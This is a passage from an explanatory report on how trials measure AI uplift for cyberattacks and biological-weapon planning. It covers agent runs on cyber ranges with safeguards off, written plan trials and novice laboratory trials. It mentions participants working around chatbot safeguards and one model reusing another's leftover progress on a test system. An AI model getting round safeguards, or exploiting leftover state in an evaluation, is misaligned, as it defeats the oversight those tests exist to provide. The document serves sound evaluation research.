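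EURECOM's summary overstates how common such false leads were. Its figure of about 20% of sessions is the share of all explanations that contained any misunderstanding (20 of 96), and half of those 20 came from people working without AI.

### When an agent does the work

All these trials measured people who worked with AI. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues instead gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, the agent that METR's staff used, to solve mostly on its own. Running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 for all of them. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

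This wasn't a randomized trial, and both the models and how they worked changed, from chatbots in 2025 to agents in 2026, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. But the rise from almost no successes on the harder challenges to success on all of them is too large for a different mix of participants to explain.

A human time ratio is of little use here because so few people finish the harder challenges unaided that there are almost no times to divide by. When an agent does the work, the person only writes instructions and occasionally restarts something. This would take just as little time if the agent failed, so a short human time is not evidence that the attack worked.

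The success rate and the cost per success are more informative:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Suppose one agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds once in ten attempts, while another costs $400 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten. Counting all attempts, the first agent costs $1,000 per success and the second about $444. Counting only successful attempts would make the first agent appear to cost a quarter as much as the second, which is the same completer bias that affects time measurements. An agent that never succeeds has no finite cost per success.

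Researchers also have to restore the target between attempts. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the practice system, saving time and money. A real attacker might benefit in the same way from a system that its owners had only partly repaired. But in a test, leftover progress makes the later model look faster and cheaper than it would from a fresh start.

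By December 2026, agents could also defeat a much harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network built for practice attacks. It had stronger security than earlier AISI ranges and, unlike them, no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs for three OpenAI models.

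| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Median time to succeed | None | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a success | None | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate distinguishes them from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from each other. Their times can still be compared, because there are no failures to leave out. GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time than GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less. The comparison would be unfair only if some GPT-6 Astra runs ended early because the model was stuck, since the figures would exclude those runs.

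The "five hours" in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. The fastest time still matters to an attacker who can afford to start a dozen runs at once and needs only one to get in, but the cost of that success would include all the other runs up to that point.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions. RAND's participants, who had to argue with chatbots that refused to help, worked in conditions closer to an ordinary user's.

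People could still differ in whether they can get an agent to work. Sperisen and colleagues say that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve RAND's challenges, but that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting. A new trial could measure what share of novices get an agent running and complete an attack with it, counting those who fail to install it as not completing the attack.

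Sperisen and colleagues also recommend adding active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. How long an attack takes to succeed would then matter again, whether a person or an agent carried it out. An attack that needs 15 hours fails if the defenders detect and block it after ten.

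## Biosecurity trials with written plans and computer tasks

Many biosecurity trials use written or computer tasks, such as writing a plan, answering a laboratory question or writing code. Participants can break into a practice network in a cyber trial, but they cannot safely carry out a biological attack. They work with or without AI up to a time limit, and their work is then scored by experts or against an answer key. The main outcome is the quality of the work rather than the time taken.

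This design avoids completer bias. Someone who runs out of time hands in an unfinished plan and gets a low score, so everyone in both arms counts towards the averages. But the trial may miss a pure gain in speed. If AI lets people write the same plan in half the time, their scores rise only if they use the time saved to improve it. The result also depends on the graders and the rubric they use to award points.

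### Two early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise with 15 teams. Teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four invented scenarios. They had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from 2023. Three extra teams with a different mix of skills also had a model, so only four of the 15 teams worked without AI.

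Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores using a geometric mean. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower figure is more sensible because a plan has to be feasible both biologically and operationally to work.

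RAND found no statistically significant difference between the scores of plans written with and without a model. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of the comparisons. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, with a p-value of 0.87, meaning that if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large 87% of the time. These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 plus or minus a point and a half, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a whole point. Mouton and colleagues think that differences in the teams' skills probably affected the scores much more than the models did. The teams had to get around the models' safeguards, so the result may not hold for a model without safeguards.

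OpenAI gave its 50 experts and 50 students up to five hours for five research tasks. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

| Change with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 10 | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness, out of 10 | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant change | No significant change |

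Judged by completion times alone, GPT-4 appeared to make no difference. The trial could have shown a saving, because the median participant finished in about three hours and was free to stop sooner. There was a hint of an effect on accuracy, especially among experts, but none of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value has to be below 0.5%. The difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. OpenAI argues that such corrections are poorly suited to this subject because they guard against false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm.

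The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, which may explain why it appeared to help the experts more. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards, which could have cancelled out time they saved elsewhere.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive. Walsh also described both as finding that a chatbot gave people no advantage. That is a stronger conclusion than OpenAI drew from its own study, since OpenAI thought GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats.

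### What earns points

Two reasonable rubrics can give the same plan very different scores. Under OpenAI's accuracy rubric, a participant who missed an early step got no points for more advanced steps in the same category. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues told graders to rate each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded.

Suppose a plan has five steps worth one point each, and only the first is wrong. If AI corrects that step, the score rises from 0 to 5 under the first rule and from 4 to 5 under the second. The first rule comes closer to measuring whether the plan would work, and the second shows more clearly which stages AI helps with.

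Graders who know which plans involved AI may mark them differently, so Gupta and colleagues had staff remove remarks such as "the LLM told me" before grading. The style of AI-assisted writing is harder to hide. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that people with AI wrote longer responses and used step-by-step lists more often. A grader might recognise that style or reward the extra length. Gupta and colleagues told graders to accept brief bullet points if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the details. This makes length matter less, but graders then have to guess what the writer knows.

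Experts also disagree about how well a plan would work, and their disagreement cannot be settled by a trial. In the Amazon study, at least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, and another expert joined them when their scores were far apart. Even so, technical experts gave biological plans written with AI an average 7% chance of reaching the final stage, while operational experts gave them 25%.

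A consistent error of this kind can change the ratio between two scores without changing the difference. If the true scores are 5% without AI and 20% with it, the difference is 15 points and the ratio is 4. A panel that rates every plan 15 points too high would report 20% and 35%. The difference is still 15 points, but the ratio falls to 1.75.

### Why a ratio needs its baseline

A rise from 2% to 8% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but among 100 people the first means six more successes and the second means 60 more. A third measure, the odds ratio, compares the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25 and an 80% chance is odds of 4, so the odds ratio for the second rise is 16.

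| Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4.0 | 6 points | 4.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 60 points | 16.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points | 4.2 |
| 50% | 80.6% | 1.6 | 30.6 points | 4.2 |

Anthropic reported uplift as a ratio when it tested its Claude 4 models in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift ratios were 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

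The control group's score limits how high these ratios can go. A perfect score is 100%, so with a control score of 25% the ratio cannot exceed 4. Anthropic had said that a ratio of 5 would indicate significant additional risk, but no model could have reached that in this trial. If the control group had scored 50%, the maximum ratio would have been 2.

A low control score also makes the ratio imprecise. Anthropic reports scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If those 13 points are the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. Most of that uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is a much larger share of 25 than of 63. The gap between Sonnet 4 (1.70) and the older Sonnet 3.7 (1.53) is too small to mean much with groups of this size.

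Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so the ratio of 2.53 also does not mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to write a plan that would work. The share of plans without a critical failure was zero in every group, and the ratio of zero to zero is undefined.

### Novices on eight task sets

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but this figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little under 18% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. If the control group had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would mean that novices with AI were right only 1.6 times as often.

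The study had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Participants with AI could use several models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Only ten people, from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, answered the questions in six of the sets. They alternated between working with AI and without it, and these assignments were not random. The other 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, did the coding and design tasks, usually one each.

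| Task set | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

Zhang and colleagues describe the fourfold rise on the pathogen test as the most extreme case, but the virology test shows a larger effect when measured as a ratio, and the coding task shows a larger effect when measured as a difference.

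All-or-nothing scoring can also produce a large ratio. In both tests at the top of the table, a participant had to pick every correct statement in a list and no wrong ones. If someone judges each of five statements correctly 60% of the time, and the judgements are independent, they get the whole question right 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. With 80% accuracy on each statement, they get it right 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Raising accuracy on each statement by a third therefore more than quadruples accuracy on whole questions. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and AI improved scores on that too, so the gain did not depend entirely on all-or-nothing scoring.

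Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because all its human participants received the main scientific paper they needed. The control arm therefore did not have to search for the paper, a step AI might have shortened.

Participants in the study also recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. On most task sets, the scores of people with AI rose as they worked, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. Since the people without AI were not catching up, AI seems to have done more than help people reach the same answers sooner. A shorter time limit would probably have produced a smaller measured uplift, because people with AI would have had less time to improve.

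In the study, novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The result therefore doesn't show that novices with AI would beat experts who had the same amount of time.

### Creating a plan and revising one

The Amazon study of July 2026 had 527 participants in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups in each domain.

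| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without AI | Revised it with AI |
| B | Wrote a plan without AI | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not take part |

The trial measured help in creating a plan (generative uplift) by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. Everyone in this comparison had six hours. The trial measured help in revising a plan (revisionist uplift) by comparing group A's plans before and after the second day.

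The revision comparison has a serious weakness, because no group revised its plans without AI. People may improve a plan just by having four more hours and a fresh look at it. If group A's scores rose by 10 points, and people revising with only the internet would have gained 8, AI would account for only 2 of those points. A fourth group that revised without AI would have separated these effects.

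To avoid overstating uplift, Gupta and colleagues confirmed "material uplift" only if AI improved the same measure in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the measure's range. Only the radiological domain met this standard. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, a repeat test no longer showed material uplift in that domain.

The rule can miss effects that matter. A fourfold rise in the estimated chance of success, from 2% to 8%, would not count because it covers only 6% of the range. The rule also excludes a model that helps people revise plans but not create them. In the chemical domain, AI improved some operational scores but not the technical ones when people revised their plans. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions, so a trial that tested only one kind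 of help could have been misleading.

The study also shows that expert praise for a model's output is not evidence of uplift. Graders judged the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones to be at expert level or better, but AI produced material uplift only in the radiological domain. A control arm is necessary because a model can give excellent instructions and still add little to what people find on the internet.

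### From a written plan to an action

A graded plan is a proxy for what someone could do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls text-based trials imperfect proxies because real attempts also depend on access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words. OpenAI's trial suggested another reason for caution, since participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, yet biological attacks are rare. If most attackers are held back by something other than a lack of information, a better plan may do little to raise the risk of an attack.

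AI may also weaken the link between a good plan and the ability to carry it out. Someone who writes a sound plan without AI probably understands much of it, but someone who copies one from a model may not. Similarly, the junior programmers who worked with a chatbot later did worse on a quiz about their own task. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model working alone scored 49%, so the novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers, without learning any biology.

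People who act on a plan also need to know whether it is right. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants without AI. Many people with AI were therefore still certain of wrong answers. A grader can take off a few points for an error that could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

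Written trials could also understate the help AI gives. A person working in a laboratory can see that a step has failed, describe the result to a model and try again, but someone writing a plan gets no such feedback. A real attacker could also spend months on the work, rather than the day or two a trial allows.

The laboratory evidence so far is inconclusive. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain on its main outcome but modest gains on intermediate steps, using models about as old as those Zhang and colleagues tested. The two trials differed in participants, tasks and scoring, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that high written scores fail to predict practical success.

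The question tests are also becoming less useful for tracking new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. Once one model scores near the maximum, a better model can't score much higher, even if it would help people far more in practice.

Few developers had published even written trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, though it evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial. Researchers could test how well written scores predict practical success by asking people to plan a harmless experiment, grading the plans and then having the same people carry them out. If plans with the same grade succeeded less often in the AI arm than in the arm without AI,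 a written trial would overstate how much AI helps people in practice.

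## Laboratory trials with novices

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. The research nonprofit Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares AI's high scores on biology tests to knowing a driving manual by heart, which doesn't guarantee being able to drive. To find out whether AI helps with laboratory work, researchers have put novices in real laboratories and tested what they made. Hong and colleagues describe the largest of these trials, which Active Site ran. It found no gain from AI on its main outcome, but people with AI succeeded at one task about six days sooner on average.

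### Practical skill

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques, such as measuring out small amounts of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and that learning to work out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection.

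A chatbot can list steps or explain an unfamiliar machine, but it can't supply the manual skill that lab work requires. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) studied how scientists would like AI to help with physical work. One scientist described details too small to see and said "you have to train your muscle memory". Participants imagined a hands-free assistant that would talk to them as they worked, with diagrams on a screen.

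### The Active Site trial

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks as many times as they liked.

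The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus, which in the trial was a harmless one that can't reproduce by itself. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed those from different arms, so the staff who tested them didn't know which came from participants with AI.

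| Share who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 points |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 points |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −3 points |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | +4 points |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point |

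None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.025. But the researchers tested only whether AI helped, not whether it harmed, which halves the p-value, and they didn't correct for testing several tasks. A correction like OpenAI's would have required a p-value below 0.0125 for each of the four individual tasks tested as secondary outcomes.

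Nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. Two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed the order. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, the rates in the table would imply that about 1.2% of the control arm and 2.0% of the AI arm completed all three. The actual shares were much higher, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and probably also because some people were good at all the tasks. The comparison therefore depended heavily on which arm a few very capable people happened to be in.

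Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it estimates a ratio of 1.3, although the observed ratio was 0.8. The estimate is higher than the observed ratio because the model assumes that AI has broadly similar effects on different tasks, so better results on the other tasks raise it. That assumption may be wrong for cloning, where the AI often gave bad advice. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

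### Progress through the steps

A novice who completes most of a task and fails at the end counts the same as one who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI arm reached 21 of them, the exception being the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently from a different way of counting.)

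This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fair coin would land heads at least 21 times out of 22 only about once in 180,000 tries, but that figure assumes independent tosses, and the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so if AI gets more people to start, the AI arm will probably stay ahead at later steps even if AI gives no further help. The tasks are not independent either, because the same 153 people did all four. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far people got in each task, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

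The first step in each task was reporting that you had started it. In most tasks, the second was requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. Some of the AI arm's lead may therefore reflect a greater readiness to begin, like the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's cyber trial. That could still matter, because people have to start a task to succeed at it.

Before the trial, the researchers had also registered one milestone for each task, a defined intermediate result that counted as partial success.

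| Share who reached the milestone | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant either. The milestone for virus production is also not a useful measure of partial progress, because people could succeed at the task without reaching it. In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without it. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, the researchers had lowered the standard for success because the small supplies they had provided made the original one unrealistic.

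### Where the six days came from

Cell culture took a restricted mean time of 39.3 days without AI and 33.3 days with it, counting anyone who never succeeded as taking the full trial. The difference of 6.0 days (interval 1.0 to 11.1) is statistically significant. These are calendar days, so at five sessions a week the difference is about four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory, and participants could spend some of those hours on other tasks.

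How much of this saving comes from more people succeeding, and how much from people succeeding sooner? The published figures allow a rough answer:

restricted mean time = s × t + (1 − s) × L

Here s is the share who succeeded, t is their average time and L is the limit, 53.2 days. Without AI, 39.3 = 0.553 × t + 0.447 × 53.2, so the people who succeeded took about 28 days on average. With AI, the same calculation gives about 24 days.

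A person who succeeds on day 28 instead of failing reduces the total by about 25 days. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with AI, so the extra successes account for about 3.4 of the six days (0.136 × 25), or about 3.9 if they came on day 24. Earlier successes account for the remaining two to two and a half days.

This calculation counts people who left the trial as failures, whereas the researchers in effect assumed in their time analysis that these people would have succeeded at the same rate as those who stayed. Using the success rates of people who attended nearly every session raises the part of the saving due to extra successes to about 3.8–4.3 days. On either calculation, more than half of the "time saving" comes from an increase in the success rate that was not statistically significant in the full comparison.

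Among participants who succeeded, the time taken fell from 28 days without AI to 24 days with it. This comparison is subject to completer bias, because AI can change which people succeed. The four-day difference therefore doesn't measure how much time AI saves any particular kind of person.

An earlier start could explain part of the gap. Participants couldn't begin cell culture until they had reached a set standard at measuring liquids or spent ten days trying. Half of the AI arm had fully succeeded at that warm-up task after 2.0 days, compared with 3.1 days in the control arm. Fewer failed attempts could also explain part of the gap, since the median number of attempts needed to succeed at cell culture was three with AI and four without, though this again describes only people who succeeded.

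The same data can also give a more impressive time saving of 14 days rather than six. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, while half of the control arm had done so by day 45. The control arm's median is so late because only slightly more than half of that arm ever succeeded, so a few more early successes could have moved it by weeks.

Restricted mean time did not differ significantly between the arms on the other tasks. Results for the warm-up were mixed, because a test comparing the arms' success curves over the whole trial did find the AI arm ahead. For the core sequence, the restricted mean was 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 with it. This comparison is almost uninformative, because about 94% of people in each arm never completed the sequence and were counted as taking the full 53 days. Even if all five people who succeeded in the control arm had finished on the first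 day, that arm's average would have been only about two and a half days lower.

Because participants could work on several tasks at once, these times reflect the efficiency of the whole workflow. For example, a person might finish cell culture sooner by putting off cloning. The AI arm did slightly worse at cloning, which fits this explanation, but the difference is far too small to support it.

### Asking sooner for the wrong materials

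People with AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups submitted correct requests at about the same rate. Timing only the first request would have shown a time saving on a step that people often had to repeat.

Even the count of correct requests was too high. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) compared the AI arm's requests with the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as though 44 people had the right materials but lacked the practical skill to use them.

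However, many of those 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right materials with an unsuitable method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

| | Original count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| People who could have succeeded in the laboratory | 56 | 29 |
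| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate | 21% | 41% |

The corrected rate may still overstate how well the average participant would have done with the right materials, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed, which suggests practical skill was still a serious obstacle.

People could choose the materials at a computer, where a chatbot should be most useful, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. The lack of a clear gain in cloning therefore partly reflects what models knew in mid-2025, and not only the limits of written advice. This evidence comes from the AI arm, so it doesn't show whether the AI misled people who would have chosen correctly with the internet alone.

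### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The researchers randomly gave five participants only the internet and the other five the internet plus ChatGPT, running the o1 model. The work had three one-day stages, and anyone who failed could start again once.

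| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all stages on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all stages within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed all stages and made detectable protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap halved when people could try again. If that pattern is real, ChatGPT may mostly have spared people a second attempt. A trial with a three-day deadline would then show a large gain in success, while one with a longer deadline would show a smaller gain and a time saving. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the final results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

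The bottom row of the table shows why it matters how researchers check the result. One person in each group completed every stage, but the final laboratory test found no sign of the protein. If timing had stopped at the end of the third day, both would have counted as successes.

In early sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues watched volunteers work with a version of ChatGPT that had voice and video, much like the assistant that the scientists in *Beyond the Desk* imagined. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but some of its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

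### Dividing a procedure into segments

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments and letting every participant attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. Researchers can then see where people fail and have a result for every person on every segment.

In the Active Site trial, the researchers supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so people who had failed at cloning could still attempt it, but people who had failed at cell culture could not. In the AI arm, 53 people succeeded at cell culture, and 14 of them (26%) went on to produce the virus. In the control arm, 42 succeeded at cell culture, and 9 of them (21%) produced the virus. If the AI arm's rate had also been 21%, its overall success rate in virus production would still have been about 3 points higher, nearly half of the 6-point gap, because more people could attempt it. A better design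 would have given everyone healthy cells at the start of virus production.

The Los Alamos team also recommends choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because AI can't raise an already high success rate by much. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but almost nobody could complete it with AI either, which left too few successes to compare. Segments reduce this risk, because at least some are likely to be neither too easy nor too hard.

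Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical tests, because people and circumstances vary so much. In both trials, detailed records did explain more than the success rates. But variation between people is also a reason to use large randomized groups. A description of ten people can show how a chatbot misleads someone, but not how often that happens or whether people without the chatbot do better.

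### Was the trial too small?

The Active Site trial was large for a laboratory study but too small for a task that so few people completed. Given the control arm's 6.6% success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They expected 58.5% of participants without AI to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. They also write that cell culture proved much easier than anticipated, but 55% of participants without AI succeeded at it, close to the 53% they had planned for.

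The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the difference in completing the core sequence runs from 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. In a separate survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 15-point gain that is hard to reconcile with the trial's results. But a gain of 7 points is still possible, and would double the number of novices who complete the sequence.

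### Better prompts and newer models

Another objection is that the novices used the AI badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. A photograph of a failed sample might have given a model more information than a novice's description. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, suggests in a post for METR that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. A determined attacker would have longer to practise.

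The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People who used the models more, or who uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. The estimate for heavier use is also very uncertain, ranging from somewhat lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds.

Participants themselves lost some confidence in AI. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. METR's software developers, by contrast, still believed at the end of their trial that AI had saved them time. Perhaps it is harder to overrate an assistant when the cells it was meant to keep alive are dead. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that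 novices learn some techniques better by seeing them. (The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since people with AI could divide their votes among several models.)

The models are now more than a year old, which may be the strongest objection to applying the results today. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models also performed much worse than newer ones when prompts were poorly written. If newer models require less skill from the user, having only four hours of training may matter less. But better advice would remove only some of the obstacles, since 17 people failed even with the right materials and method. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift, a prediction not yet confirmed in the laboratory.

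AISI has reported more positive findings than Active Site. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news report on AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

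These results are consistent with the Active Site trial. The fivefold figure is for writing a procedure, and novices in other written trials also made large gains with AI. The finding that novices can succeed at hard tasks also fits, since a few people in both arms of the Active Site trial did. Estimating uplift in the lab would require knowing how many novices succeeded with AI and how many did without it.

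Automation could make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and control the instruments. The researchers didn't measure how much the laboratory would help a novice. The person making the request may need little practical skill, but skilled people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. A trial in such a laboratory would need to count these people's time and skill as well as the user's.

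### Novices or experts

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with scientific training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a new model may help experts before it helps beginners. Past cases also suggest that people who attempt biological attacks may have scientific training. The FBI concluded that an experienced US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with advanced scientific training when it tried to make biological weapons. Developers who wait for novices to succeed before strengthening safeguards may act too late.

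The main argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a country with 300 million people, including 200,000 with doctorates in biology, would have about 300 potential attackers without such a doctorate and 0.2 with one. AI would then have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's to add the same number of successful attacks in each group. The calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to attempt an attack, which may be wrong, and that every successful attack does the same harm. It also leaves out people with some training, such as biology graduates, who may be both numerous and capable enough to benefit.

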